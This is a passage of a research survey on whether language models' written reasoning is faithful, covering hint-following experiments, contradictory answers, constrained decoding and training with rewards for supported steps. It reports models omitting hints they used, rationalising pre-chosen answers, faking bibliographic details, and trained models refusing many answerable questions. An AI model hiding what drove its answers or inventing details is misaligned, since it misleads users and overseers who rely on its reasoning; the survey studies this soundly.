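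Another of their experiments gives weaker support. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it for nearly 90% of questions. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the chains that omitted the hint were merely incomplete. But if only 13% of a model's chains mentioned the hint, a set of 16 would still include at least one mention about 89% of the time, and a user normally sees one chain. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares.

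### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that make the same comparison in opposite directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Answering yes to both, or no to both, is a contradiction.

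One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, and its written reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no again, and its written reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

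The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- It leaned towards yes or towards no on that whole group of questions.
- The question it did worse on was one where this lean gave the wrong answer.

By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These rates depend on how clear the questions are. They ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

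In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed only its facts. For example, it might give a film one release date when answering the first question and another when answering the second, so that each date supported the same answer. In another 18% of these pairs, the model used the same facts but changed its argument.

The facts may change because the model leans towards "no" first and then writes a date that fits, or because the wording of the question leads it to recall a different date, which then produces the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because they could to some extent detect the lean in the model's internal state before it began to reason. They acknowledge that they haven't established which comes first.

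A system that corrects facts should fix the answer if the wrong date produced it. But if the model was already likely to give that answer and wrote the date to fit, it could incorporate the correction and give another argument for the same answer, as Gemini did with the salt flat.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the model identified the step as invalid.

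The same solution contains a harmless slip that occurred naturally. For n = 1, it lists a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, which don't satisfy the equation. It then correctly calculates 2(3) + 3(2) = 4(3), using b = 2 and c = 3.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

A model can follow a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without working anything out, so it can use the hint without mentioning it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test with questions that models couldn't answer without a clue. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

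This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' earlier finding that the steps mattered most on problems the model couldn't answer directly. A hard clue forces the model to write down some of its work, so a reader can learn from the text even if it is incomplete. However, METR's finding is about detecting that a model used a clue, and doesn't show that each step is accurate. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining and some changes in architecture also let models solve more problems without written work.

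Critics mainly object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's decision. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret models. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. A doctor who relies on such an explanation needs to know what actually led to the recommendation, and an influence missing from the explanation could matter a great deal.

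Defenders of chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning care more about whether the written steps are useful evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this case in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*. According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, nostalgebraist argues that other methods of explaining models have similar faithfulness problems and give less expressive explanations.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the experiments than about what follows from them. When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, critics conclude that its reasoning gives a false account of the decision. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the rest of the account may still be true, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. How far results from short multiple-choice questions apply to long tasks is also an open factual question.

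Arcuschin and colleagues take a position between the two, considering written reasoning more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. This seems sensible for factual errors. A false line is a good reason to check the answer, though the answer may still be correct. Reasoning with no false lines is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model may have written it to support an answer it had already chosen.

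### The consequence for constraints

Making every written step factual improves the answer only to the extent that the answer depends on those steps. Correcting the steps would not have raised GPT-4's score on the JEEBench problems that it got right with wrong reasoning, although it would have made those solutions more useful to a student. The gain should be largest in calculations too long for the model to do without writing out the steps.

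Developers can estimate this gain before they build anything by taking solutions with a false step, correcting that step by hand, letting the model continue, and counting how many wrong answers become right. Inserting errors into correct solutions is easier but less informative, partly because a model may detect a crude inserted error more readily than its own mistakes.

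## Restricting what the model can write

Someone who corrects a false step by hand has to recognise it first. The 2023 question raises the more ambitious possibility of software that stops the model from writing the false step.

The proposal requires a set of facts F and a list of rules for drawing conclusions. A text is permitted if each of its statements either belongs to F or follows, by one use of a rule, from statements in F or earlier in the text. At each step, the software blocks any token that would make a permitted text impossible to complete. Any finished text would meet Creswell and Shanahan's definition of a valid trace, with F as the context.

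Nobody can restrict a model to valid inferences in ordinary English, because no program can reliably tell whether one English sentence follows from others. Researchers have instead enforced validity in short stretches of fixed notation and left the rest of the text unrestricted. The method works within those stretches, but it doesn't make the model choose a useful step, and blocking tokens has side effects.

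### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds two steps to the usual loop, after the model has computed its probabilities for the next token and before the software picks one:

1. A second program, which has followed the text so far, lists the tokens that could still lead to a permitted text.
2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

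If the allowed tokens have total probability Z, an allowed token with probability p ends up with p/Z. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about where the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born, and gives a probability of 0.6 to "Tampa", 0.3 to "Mobile" and 0.1 to everything else. If F lists only Mobile, then Z is 0.3 and "Mobile" gets 0.3/0.3 = 1.

The rule is usually a grammar that describes a format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. The second program is then a parser, as in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023). A grammar can require the acceleration of the sliding block to be a number, but it allows both 3 and 4.8. To rule out factual errors, the second program needs access to some facts.

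### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, such as "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile". Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, used such a graph as F:

1. Starting from the people, places or things named in the question, the software collects every path of up to two links.
2. It writes the paths out as text and stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch.
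3. A small model, fine-tuned for the task, writes a path. At each token, it can only continue along a branch of the trie.
4. When the path is complete, the software lifts the constraint and the model proposes an answer.
5. A larger model reads ten such paths and proposed answers, and writes the final answer without any constraint.

With ChatGPT as the larger model, the system gave at least one correct answer for 92.6% of the fairly simple questions in WebQSP and 72.7% of those in the harder CWQ, compared with 59.3% and 34.7% for ChatGPT alone. The system's results were strong for 2024, although the best earlier system that used a graph had already reached 90.7% on WebQSP.

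Luo and colleagues report that the paths behind correct answers were in the graph 100% of the time, which the trie guarantees. Without the trie, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ had a path that was in the graph, yet the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On WebQSP, the trie improved both the paths and the share of correct answers.

One example concerns JaMarcus Russell's birthplace. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, but then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the constraint, the path also led to Mobile.

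In another example, the question is who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. The constrained path runs from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right and both links are true, but the path doesn't establish that they are married, since two people can have a child without being married. The trie checks only that each link exists, so it can allow a path whose links don't together answer the question.

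Choosing a relevant path also took training. Under the same constraint, the system found a correct answer for 28% of questions when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paths without fine-tuning, and for 93% after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters reached 87%, compared with 39% for a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned. All these models could write only paths that were in the graph, so the differences came from which paths they chose.

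### Certified deductions

A knowledge graph contains facts but no rules for deriving new ones. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, added the rules with a tool called LogicGuide. The model writes ordinary text until it opens a marked block, and inside the block the tool restricts what it can write. A solution has three parts:

1. The model translates the problem's assumptions into formal notation. The tool makes sure that the notation is well formed.
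2. The model states the goal in the same notation.
3. For each deduction, a theorem-proving program lists every conclusion that follows in one step from the assumptions and earlier deductions. The model has to write one of them, and then restates it in English.

The tests included problems about invented creatures, such as the one where InstructGPT wrote the unsupported "Numpuses are jompuses". Inside a deduction block, a model can't make that error unless it has already written the false rule into its assumptions. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo became nearly perfect on these problems. On ProofWriter, which uses real words but random rules, their accuracy rose from chance to about 80%. The weaker LLaMA 13B gained 10 to 20 points on problems with invented or false rules, but did worse on ProofWriter because it often translated the assumptions inconsistently.

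Poesia and colleagues also wrote 60 longer problems about which actions a set of instructions permits, such as whether an assistant may change a calendar event. GPT-3 improved from 61.6% to 80.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66.7% to 78.3%.

The guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, usually because they had dropped a "not" in translation. More often they failed to derive an answer. For example, a model might write "sees" in one assumption and "see" in another, which the tool treats as unrelated, or make a series of valid deductions that never reached the goal. If no deductions remained, the tool had the model write "nothing" in the block. Models without the tool almost always guessed, but guided models that wrote "nothing" then wrote that they couldn't tell in 78% of cases, although the prompt contained no example of this.

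The constraint doesn't apply outside the blocks. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived from the problem's odd rules that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep. It then wrote in ordinary text that this contradicted Sam being a snake, and gave up.

These are old models, and newer ones need less help with such short problems. The closest successors are systems built on proof assistants, which usually check a finished proof instead of limiting which token the model can write next.

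### What the guarantee covers

Such a constraint guarantees that every statement in the restricted parts of the text belongs to F or follows from it by the permitted rules. Whether the solution is correct depends on several other things, as the block problem shows.

Everything in F has to be true. If F contains the false law that uses the mass in place of the normal force, the software will certify the wrong answer. It will also prevent the model from correcting the error, because the true friction of 4 N no longer follows from F.

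F also has to be complete. Suppose the rules define the net force as the sum of the listed horizontal forces, and F lists the pull and the friction. The model then can't treat the pull as the net force, an error that a filter for false statements would miss. But if F omits friction, the sum is 10 N and the software certifies the wrong answer, 5. In LogicGuide, the model itself writes the formal assumptions, so a model that fails to recall friction when solving the problem may also leave it out of F.

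Someone also has to encode the facts correctly. LogicGuide can reject a badly formed assumption, but it can't check a well-formed one against the English sentence it came from, so it didn't catch the dropped "not".

Finally, the permitted step has to be useful. From the data about the block, a model could validly derive its weight in several units and never calculate the acceleration. In both the planning failures with LogicGuide and the poor choices by untrained models in graph-constrained reasoning, the models took permitted steps that weren't useful.

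Restricting quotations has a similar limit. Poesia and colleagues suggested but did not test a tool that would force any quotation to match a sentence on a trusted web page. A legal research system that used it could not invent a quotation, but it could still quote a real case in support of the opposite of what the court decided.

### Favouring the supplied text over memory

Context-aware decoding is a milder method, which blocks nothing. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for cases where a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. At each token, the model computes its probabilities twice, with the document and without it. The software then favours the tokens that the document made more likely:

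new score = (probability with the document) × (probability with ÷ probability without)^α

It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model's output is unchanged.

In one of their examples, the document lists three World Cups won by Argentina, but LLaMA still answers "Two", which was right before 2022. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.9 without it, and gives "three" a probability of 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it. With α = 1, "two" scores 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and "three" scores 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives "three" a probability of 0.8.

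Shi and colleagues tested this with NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents have the real answer replaced by a random name. The accuracy of LLaMA 30B, measured by agreement with the altered document, rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, so the model still failed on most of the questions. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, already scored 73.0% and rose only to 77.1%. On the original questions and documents, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having been trained on that dataset.

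The method favours a document even when the document is wrong or irrelevant. It might well have increased the harm in the DeR² experiment, where most models did worse with distracting papers than with no papers. Later versions include *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) and *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), which aims to avoid making answers worse.

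### Why blocking tokens distorts the choice

Blocking a token as soon as it breaks the rule can strongly favour texts to which the model assigned a low probability. Suppose the model begins a text with opening A with probability 0.9 and with opening B with probability 0.1. The rule allows only 1% of the continuations of A (weighted by their probability) but all the continuations of B.

Neither opening breaks the rule, so the software allows both, and the model picks A 90% of the time. It then has to write one of the rare continuations of A that the rule permits. The alternative is to let the model write freely and keep only the texts that satisfy the rule. Texts that satisfy the rule and begin with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of everything the model writes, and those that begin with B make up 0.1. A's share of the kept texts is therefore 0.009/0.109, or about 8%.

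A model may assign a high probability to an opening because a false statement was likely to follow it. If the software then blocks that statement, the model can't go back and change the opening, so it has to finish with a true continuation to which it had assigned a low probability.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it wrote one correctly about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Half of the permitted strings that start with 1 also end in 1, so the model could have satisfied both the prompt and the grammar. But it began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000. Only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

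Letting the model write freely and discarding outputs that break the rule avoids the distortion, but it takes about nine attempts per success in the example with A and B, and far more when the rule is strict. Park and colleagues propose multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model would satisfy the rule if it wrote freely from there. For the two openings, these chances are 0.01 and 1, which gives exactly the 8% above.

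Computing the exact chance that an opening will lead to a permitted output isn't feasible, because it would mean considering every possible continuation. The ASAp algorithm estimates it instead. It first samples with ordinary blocking and records how much probability the software blocked. It then lowers its estimate for the openings that led to blocked continuations and samples again. With enough samples, the results approach the right proportions.

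ASAp can need many samples before its estimates become accurate. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the estimates had barely improved by the end. The effect on correctness was also mixed. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times and ordinary blocking only 12 times, but on another, ASAp did so 69 times and ordinary blocking 363 times. In the second case, the distortion from ordinary blocking happened to favour correct programs. ASAp aims to restore the model's own relative probabilities for the permitted texts, and these may favour incorrect answers.

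More recent work tries to make the correction faster. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some distortion in return for speed. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use 1,000 freely written texts per grammar to train a small model that predicts the chance of success from the parser's current state. The method takes at most 25% longer than plain blocking, whereas ASAp can take 20 times as long. On average, the method's outputs were four to five times closer to the right proportions than those of plain blocking, and about ten times closer than those of ASAp.

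All of this work concerns the grammars of programming languages and similar notations, where a parser's state is a compact summary of what can come next. It is less clear that a similarly compact summary could predict whether a model will get from a half-finished proof to a supported conclusion.

### Whether constraints harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely* (2024) found that strict output formats can make models worse at reasoning, though they can help with classification. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the harm mathematically. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token, after a single pass through its layers. Some problems, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a large network, seem to need more computation than that. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture, and it covers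 only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs.

The paper's remedy, also called CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between two markers. The software starts blocking tokens that would break the grammar when the model writes the opening marker, and stops when the model writes the closing one. The model can switch the grammar on and off this way several times in one solution.

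They tested it on school word problems with letters in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas:

| Model | Grammar throughout | No grammar, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Some of the gain comes from repairing notation. Without a grammar, 18% of the formulas from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were malformed, compared with 6% under CRANE.

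Researchers still disagree about how much of the harm comes from blocking tokens. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. In six open models with thinking off, asking lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing lowered them by another 1.6. Asking did not lower scores for several newer commercial models, but enforcement could still cause a sharp drop. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell 3 points when it was asked for XML format and 59 points when the software enforced it.

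*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 200 school word problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that many comparisons are unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models received different prompts. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding did at least as well in their tests of eleven open models. They also prove that blocking can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the rule allows it and the reasoning before it stays the same. The probability of the correct answer under the constraint is

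P(correct) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one position. No Z is greater than 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

This is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose the correct text begins with B and has a probability of 0.05. Blocking leaves it at 0.05, because the software blocks nothing while the model writes that text. Keeping only the permitted texts would raise it to 0.05/0.109, or 46%. Blocking is therefore no worse here than no constraint, but it misses most of the possible benefit.

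The proof also doesn't rule out losses like the 25 points for Llama. Under its scoring, a right answer in the wrong format is wrong, and it doesn't cover grammars that change the reasoning. Constraints on reasoning matter most for the 2023 question, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these can help or hurt, because a rule may exclude good solutions along with bad ones.

The drop in performance also seems to depend on how hard the problem is for the model. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a JSON requirement made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a task well within its ability, but lowered the smaller Claude Haiku's score by 36 points. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. When the models that struggled reasoned first and formatted their answers afterwards, they recovered 80 to 87% of the loss.

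Most of these studies support letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. This avoids the harm by leaving the reasoning unconstrained, but the missing laws and misapplied theorems occur in the reasoning. CRANE guarantees that the final formula is well-formed, not that the text before it is true. LogicGuide is a compromise that lets the model write freely between deductions, but it only works on problems that the model can translate into logic.

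### Requirements the model struggles to meet

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, studied what models do when the facts they have learned don't fit a requirement. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each had to list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, without looking anything up. Most famous papers on these topics appeared at conferences or as preprints. The prompt required the models to fill in every bibliographic field, including volume and page numbers, and gave them no option to decline.

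Student annotators searched for each of the 250 papers that a model listed in each setting. The table gives the percentage with each fault:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, no thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking | Gemini, minimal thinking | Gemini, high thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
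| Invented paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

With thinking, the models broke the rule much less often but falsified more of the details. In one case, a model cited a well-known NeurIPS paper on forecasting as an IEEE journal article and made up the volume and page numbers. Such an entry is harder to catch than an invented paper because a search for the title finds a real one.

Journal articles on these topics do exist, so the requirement was hard to meet but not impossible, although Niimi describes it as one that the models' knowledge could not satisfy. With thinking, GPT-5.2's number of fully accurate entries, counting conference papers, rose from 140 to 166, while Gemini's fell from 158 to 123. The rise in invented papers for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance.

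The requirement came from the prompt, and no software blocked any tokens. The models could have broken it by listing a conference paper, as they mostly did without thinking. Constrained decoding would remove that option. If it enforced only the format, a model that could recall only conference papers would have to invent a volume number. If it allowed only entries from a database of real articles, the model couldn't invent anything, but it might have to list an irrelevant article.

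A rule can avoid this by giving the model a way to decline. In LogicGuide, the model writes "nothing" when no deduction is available, and the models usually then wrote that they couldn't answer. But this helps only when the permitted deductions run out. A model with many permitted steps, none of them useful, can continue indefinitely without breaking a rule.

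## Training models to keep to the evidence

Training changes a model's weights so that it is less likely to write an unsupported step, while blocking tokens restricts its output without changing the weights. Training doesn't guarantee that any particular solution will be free of unsupported steps, but it works in ordinary English, where no program can list the permitted continuations.

### What a reward for the right answer leaves in place

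Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. In GRPO, a common version, the size of the change depends on each solution's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

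Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and one of four solutions is right. The right solution's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong solution's advantage is about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage.

If the solution with the right answer to the block problem contains two errors that cancel (0.2 × 20 = 5 and 10 − 5 = 6), training reinforces both. If another solution has all the physics right but gets the last division wrong, training makes its correct steps less likely. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) states as a theorem that, with reward r and T steps, each step in effect receives r/T, whether or not it is correct, and concludes that training keeps amplifying the wrong steps.

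That seems too strong for errors that affect the answer. A model that writes 0.2 × 20 = 5 will usually get the acceleration wrong, so training over many solutions should discourage that line. The errors most likely to remain are those that don't make the answer wrong, such as irrelevant claims and false lines the model doesn't use.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such errors. Ten models answered questions about supplied passages. Some questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles, and others came from logic exams. A step counts as faithful if the passages support it or it follows from them. Three judge models labelled more than 640,000 steps, and all three agreed on 79% of them. The researchers used solutions on which the judges largely agreed as training data. For the test set, they chose 437 solutions on which the judges disagreed. Pairs of people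 labelled every step in these solutions independently, and a fifth person settled disputes.

Of the test solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The set contains only contentious cases, so this isn't a rate for ordinary use. Pham and colleagues also trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added reward for faithful steps. The table gives the percentage of steps that another model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged faithful:

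| Model size | Untrained | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

The answer reward improved all three models' answers but made two models' steps less faithful. Adding the step reward improved both answers and steps, though the gain in faithfulness was large only for the smallest model.

### Rewarding supported sentences

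*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) adds judgements of individual reasoning steps to GRPO. It uses MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts. One asks when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. The required evidence is that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. The verifier, Llama-3.3-70B, compares each sentence of a solution with these facts. A sentence about another of his songs would fail even if the supplied documents supported it, because the question doesn't need it.

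These judgements decide which sentences the training affects:

| | Sentence the evidence supports | Unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Solution with a positive advantage | Fully reinforced | No change |
| Solution with a negative advantage | No change | Fully penalised |

Training would therefore not reward two errors that cancel out, or penalise sound steps that come before a final slip. Omissions are harder to penalise. If a model leaves out friction and otherwise writes only supported sentences, training can discourage only a sentence that treats the pull as the net force, and the model may not write one.

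The reward for the answer also discourages guessing. If the untrained model gets a share x₀ of questions right and y₀ wrong, the reward is y₀ for a right answer, −x₀ for a wrong one, and zero for a needless refusal. On MuSiQue, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, so a guess has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.592/(0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. This is close to the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

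During training, the share of supported sentences in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It hardly changed under ordinary GRPO. The headline accuracy was almost the same for both methods, 82.4% for FaithRL and 82.8% for GRPO, but half of the test questions lacked a necessary document, and for those "I don't know" counted as right. Averages over the three test sets, in percent, show what changed:

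| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 49.3 | 78.2 | 70.7 |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 18.7 | 16.2 | 8.7 |
| Answerable questions: refused | 32.0 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Unanswerable questions: refused | 86.3 | 87.5 | 94.1 |

FaithRL halved the wrong answers to answerable questions, but the model also refused to answer a fifth of those questions. This tradeoff suits a legal research tool but not an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

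Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the reward for the answer. That reward alone cut the overall rate of wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, and adding the sentence checks lowered it to 7.3%. The checks also helped recover accuracy, which had dropped to 79.8%.

Gui and colleagues also found that, when a solution used all the required evidence, it reached the right answer 72.9% of the time for the untrained Qwen model and 91.2% after training. The untrained model therefore failed more than a quarter of the time even with all the evidence, and training seems to have improved how it combined the facts.

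A different method from the same month, also called FaithRL, cuts off a small model's reasoning at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from the sound part (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, 2026). Training can then compare two continuations of the same beginning.

### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

Liu and colleagues address this question with CRAFT, which also trains models to answer from supplied documents. The model has to write a plan, list the documents it will use, reason from them and then answer. It earns separate rewards for the format, for listing the right documents and for the right answer. A fourth reward comes from a judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which makes four yes-or-no checks:

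- The reasoning follows the plan.
- The reasoning cites only the listed documents.
- The cited documents support its claims.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.

Accuracy and faithfulness both rose in a 7-billion-parameter model. On MuSiQue, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of solutions the judge considered faithful overall rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could not handle the full format and answered no MuSiQue questions correctly.

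The judge's reward contributed little to this. Without it, the 7B model still reached 51.5% accuracy and 82.0% faithfulness on MuSiQue. Across all formats and question sets, the judge added about 1.8 points to accuracy and 1.9 to faithfulness. Both gains appeared in all 12 comparisons, so rewarding faithfulness did not reduce accuracy here.

Some of the 25-point gain in faithfulness probably comes from learning to follow the output format. In a simpler format, with only reasoning and an answer, the untrained model already scored 76.5%, because the judge had fewer things to check. Training in that format with rewards only for the answer and the layout, not for the judge's score, raised faithfulness by about 5 points on two question sets and lowered it by 0.8 points on the third. An answer reward doesn't always make reasoning less faithful, and the drops in Pham and colleagues' experiment may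 depend on the model and the task.

### Restating the facts

In *REFACT*, Jin, Dai and colleagues (2026) train models to quote the facts they need while they reason. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1, first writes example solutions that quote the source between markers, and Qwen3 models learn to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for following the format, answering correctly, and giving quotations that are traceable and sufficient. Quotations are traceable if they appear among the facts annotated as supporting the answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o can work out the right answer from them alone.

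The second property turned out to matter more. The table gives average answer scores on five sets of questions about long documents, measured by word overlap with the reference answer (100 is a perfect match):

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation only | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| With rewards for format and answer | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| With traceable quotations as well | 54.4 | 56.5 |
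| With sufficient quotations as well | 55.3 | 58.4 |

Rewarding accurate quotation alone made both models' answers slightly worse. As with a filter for false statements, a model can quote only genuine facts and still leave out the one needed to answer the question.

The trained models also wrote less. Qwen3-4B's reasoning shrank from 969 tokens to 401 on average. In one example, the question asks which body of water is near the birthplace of George Mills, a footballer born in Deptford. The untrained model found the expected answer, the River Thames, then kept looking and changed its answer to Deptford Creek. The trained model quoted the two relevant sentences and chose the Thames. It then quoted a third, about the nearby River Ravensbourne, but kept its answer. (The creek is arguably a fair answer too.)

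Training made Qwen3-8B less likely to answer from memory when a document contradicted what the model had learned. The rate fell from 20.8% to 13.1% on questions that needed one fact, but only from 22.3% to 18.2% on questions that needed several.

### Which errors training removes

These methods all teach models to use supplied documents. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, studied physics problems, where the model has to bring up the laws itself. They trained four small models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, as follows:

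1. The model writes a solution in numbered steps.
2. GPT-4o compares it with a reference solution and finds the first error.
3. The model receives feedback suited to the error. For a misread problem, this is an instruction to reread it; for a misapplied concept, relevant formulas from a collection; and for a calculation error, the output of a Python program.
4. The model revises its solution, and training reinforces the revision according to its reward, e/(n + 1), where e is the number of the first wrong step and n the number of steps.

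A five-step solution earns 1/6 if its first error is in step 1 and 4/6 if its first error is in step 4. A revision without errors earns 1. The trained models receive no feedback at test time.

All four improved on PhysicsQA, a set of 370 problems. Among the wrong answers, the share with a calculation error fell in three of the four models, while misapplied concepts still appeared in more than 42% for every model. These are shares of a shrinking total, however. Multiplying them by the share of wrong answers gives a rough rate over all problems. The table compares the untrained models, prompted to reason step by step, with the trained ones, in percent:

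| Model | Right answers | Concept errors, of wrong answers | Concept errors, of all problems | Calculation errors, of wrong answers | Calculation errors, of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31 → 50 | 39 → 66 | 27 → 33 | 52 → 31 | 36 → 16 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 21 → 39 | 90 → 69 | 71 → 42 | 55 → 28 | 43 → 17 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 28 → 47 | 74 → 43 | 53 → 23 | 38 → 39 | 27 → 21 |
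| Phi 3.5 Mini | 33 → 53 | 51 → 57 | 34 → 27 | 57 → 24 | 38 → 11 |

Measured over all problems, all four models made fewer calculation errors than before. Three also made fewer concept errors, while Qwen made more. Phi made fewer concept errors, but they were a larger share of its mistakes. These comparisons are approximate because one answer can contain several kinds of error and the human evaluators classified only solutions with the required structure.

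Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that concept errors persist because a model can retrieve the right law and still misapply it. DeR² showed the same difficulty in much larger models. Jaiswal and colleagues did not test the three kinds of feedback separately and trained each model only once, so their experiment doesn't show which part of the training helped.

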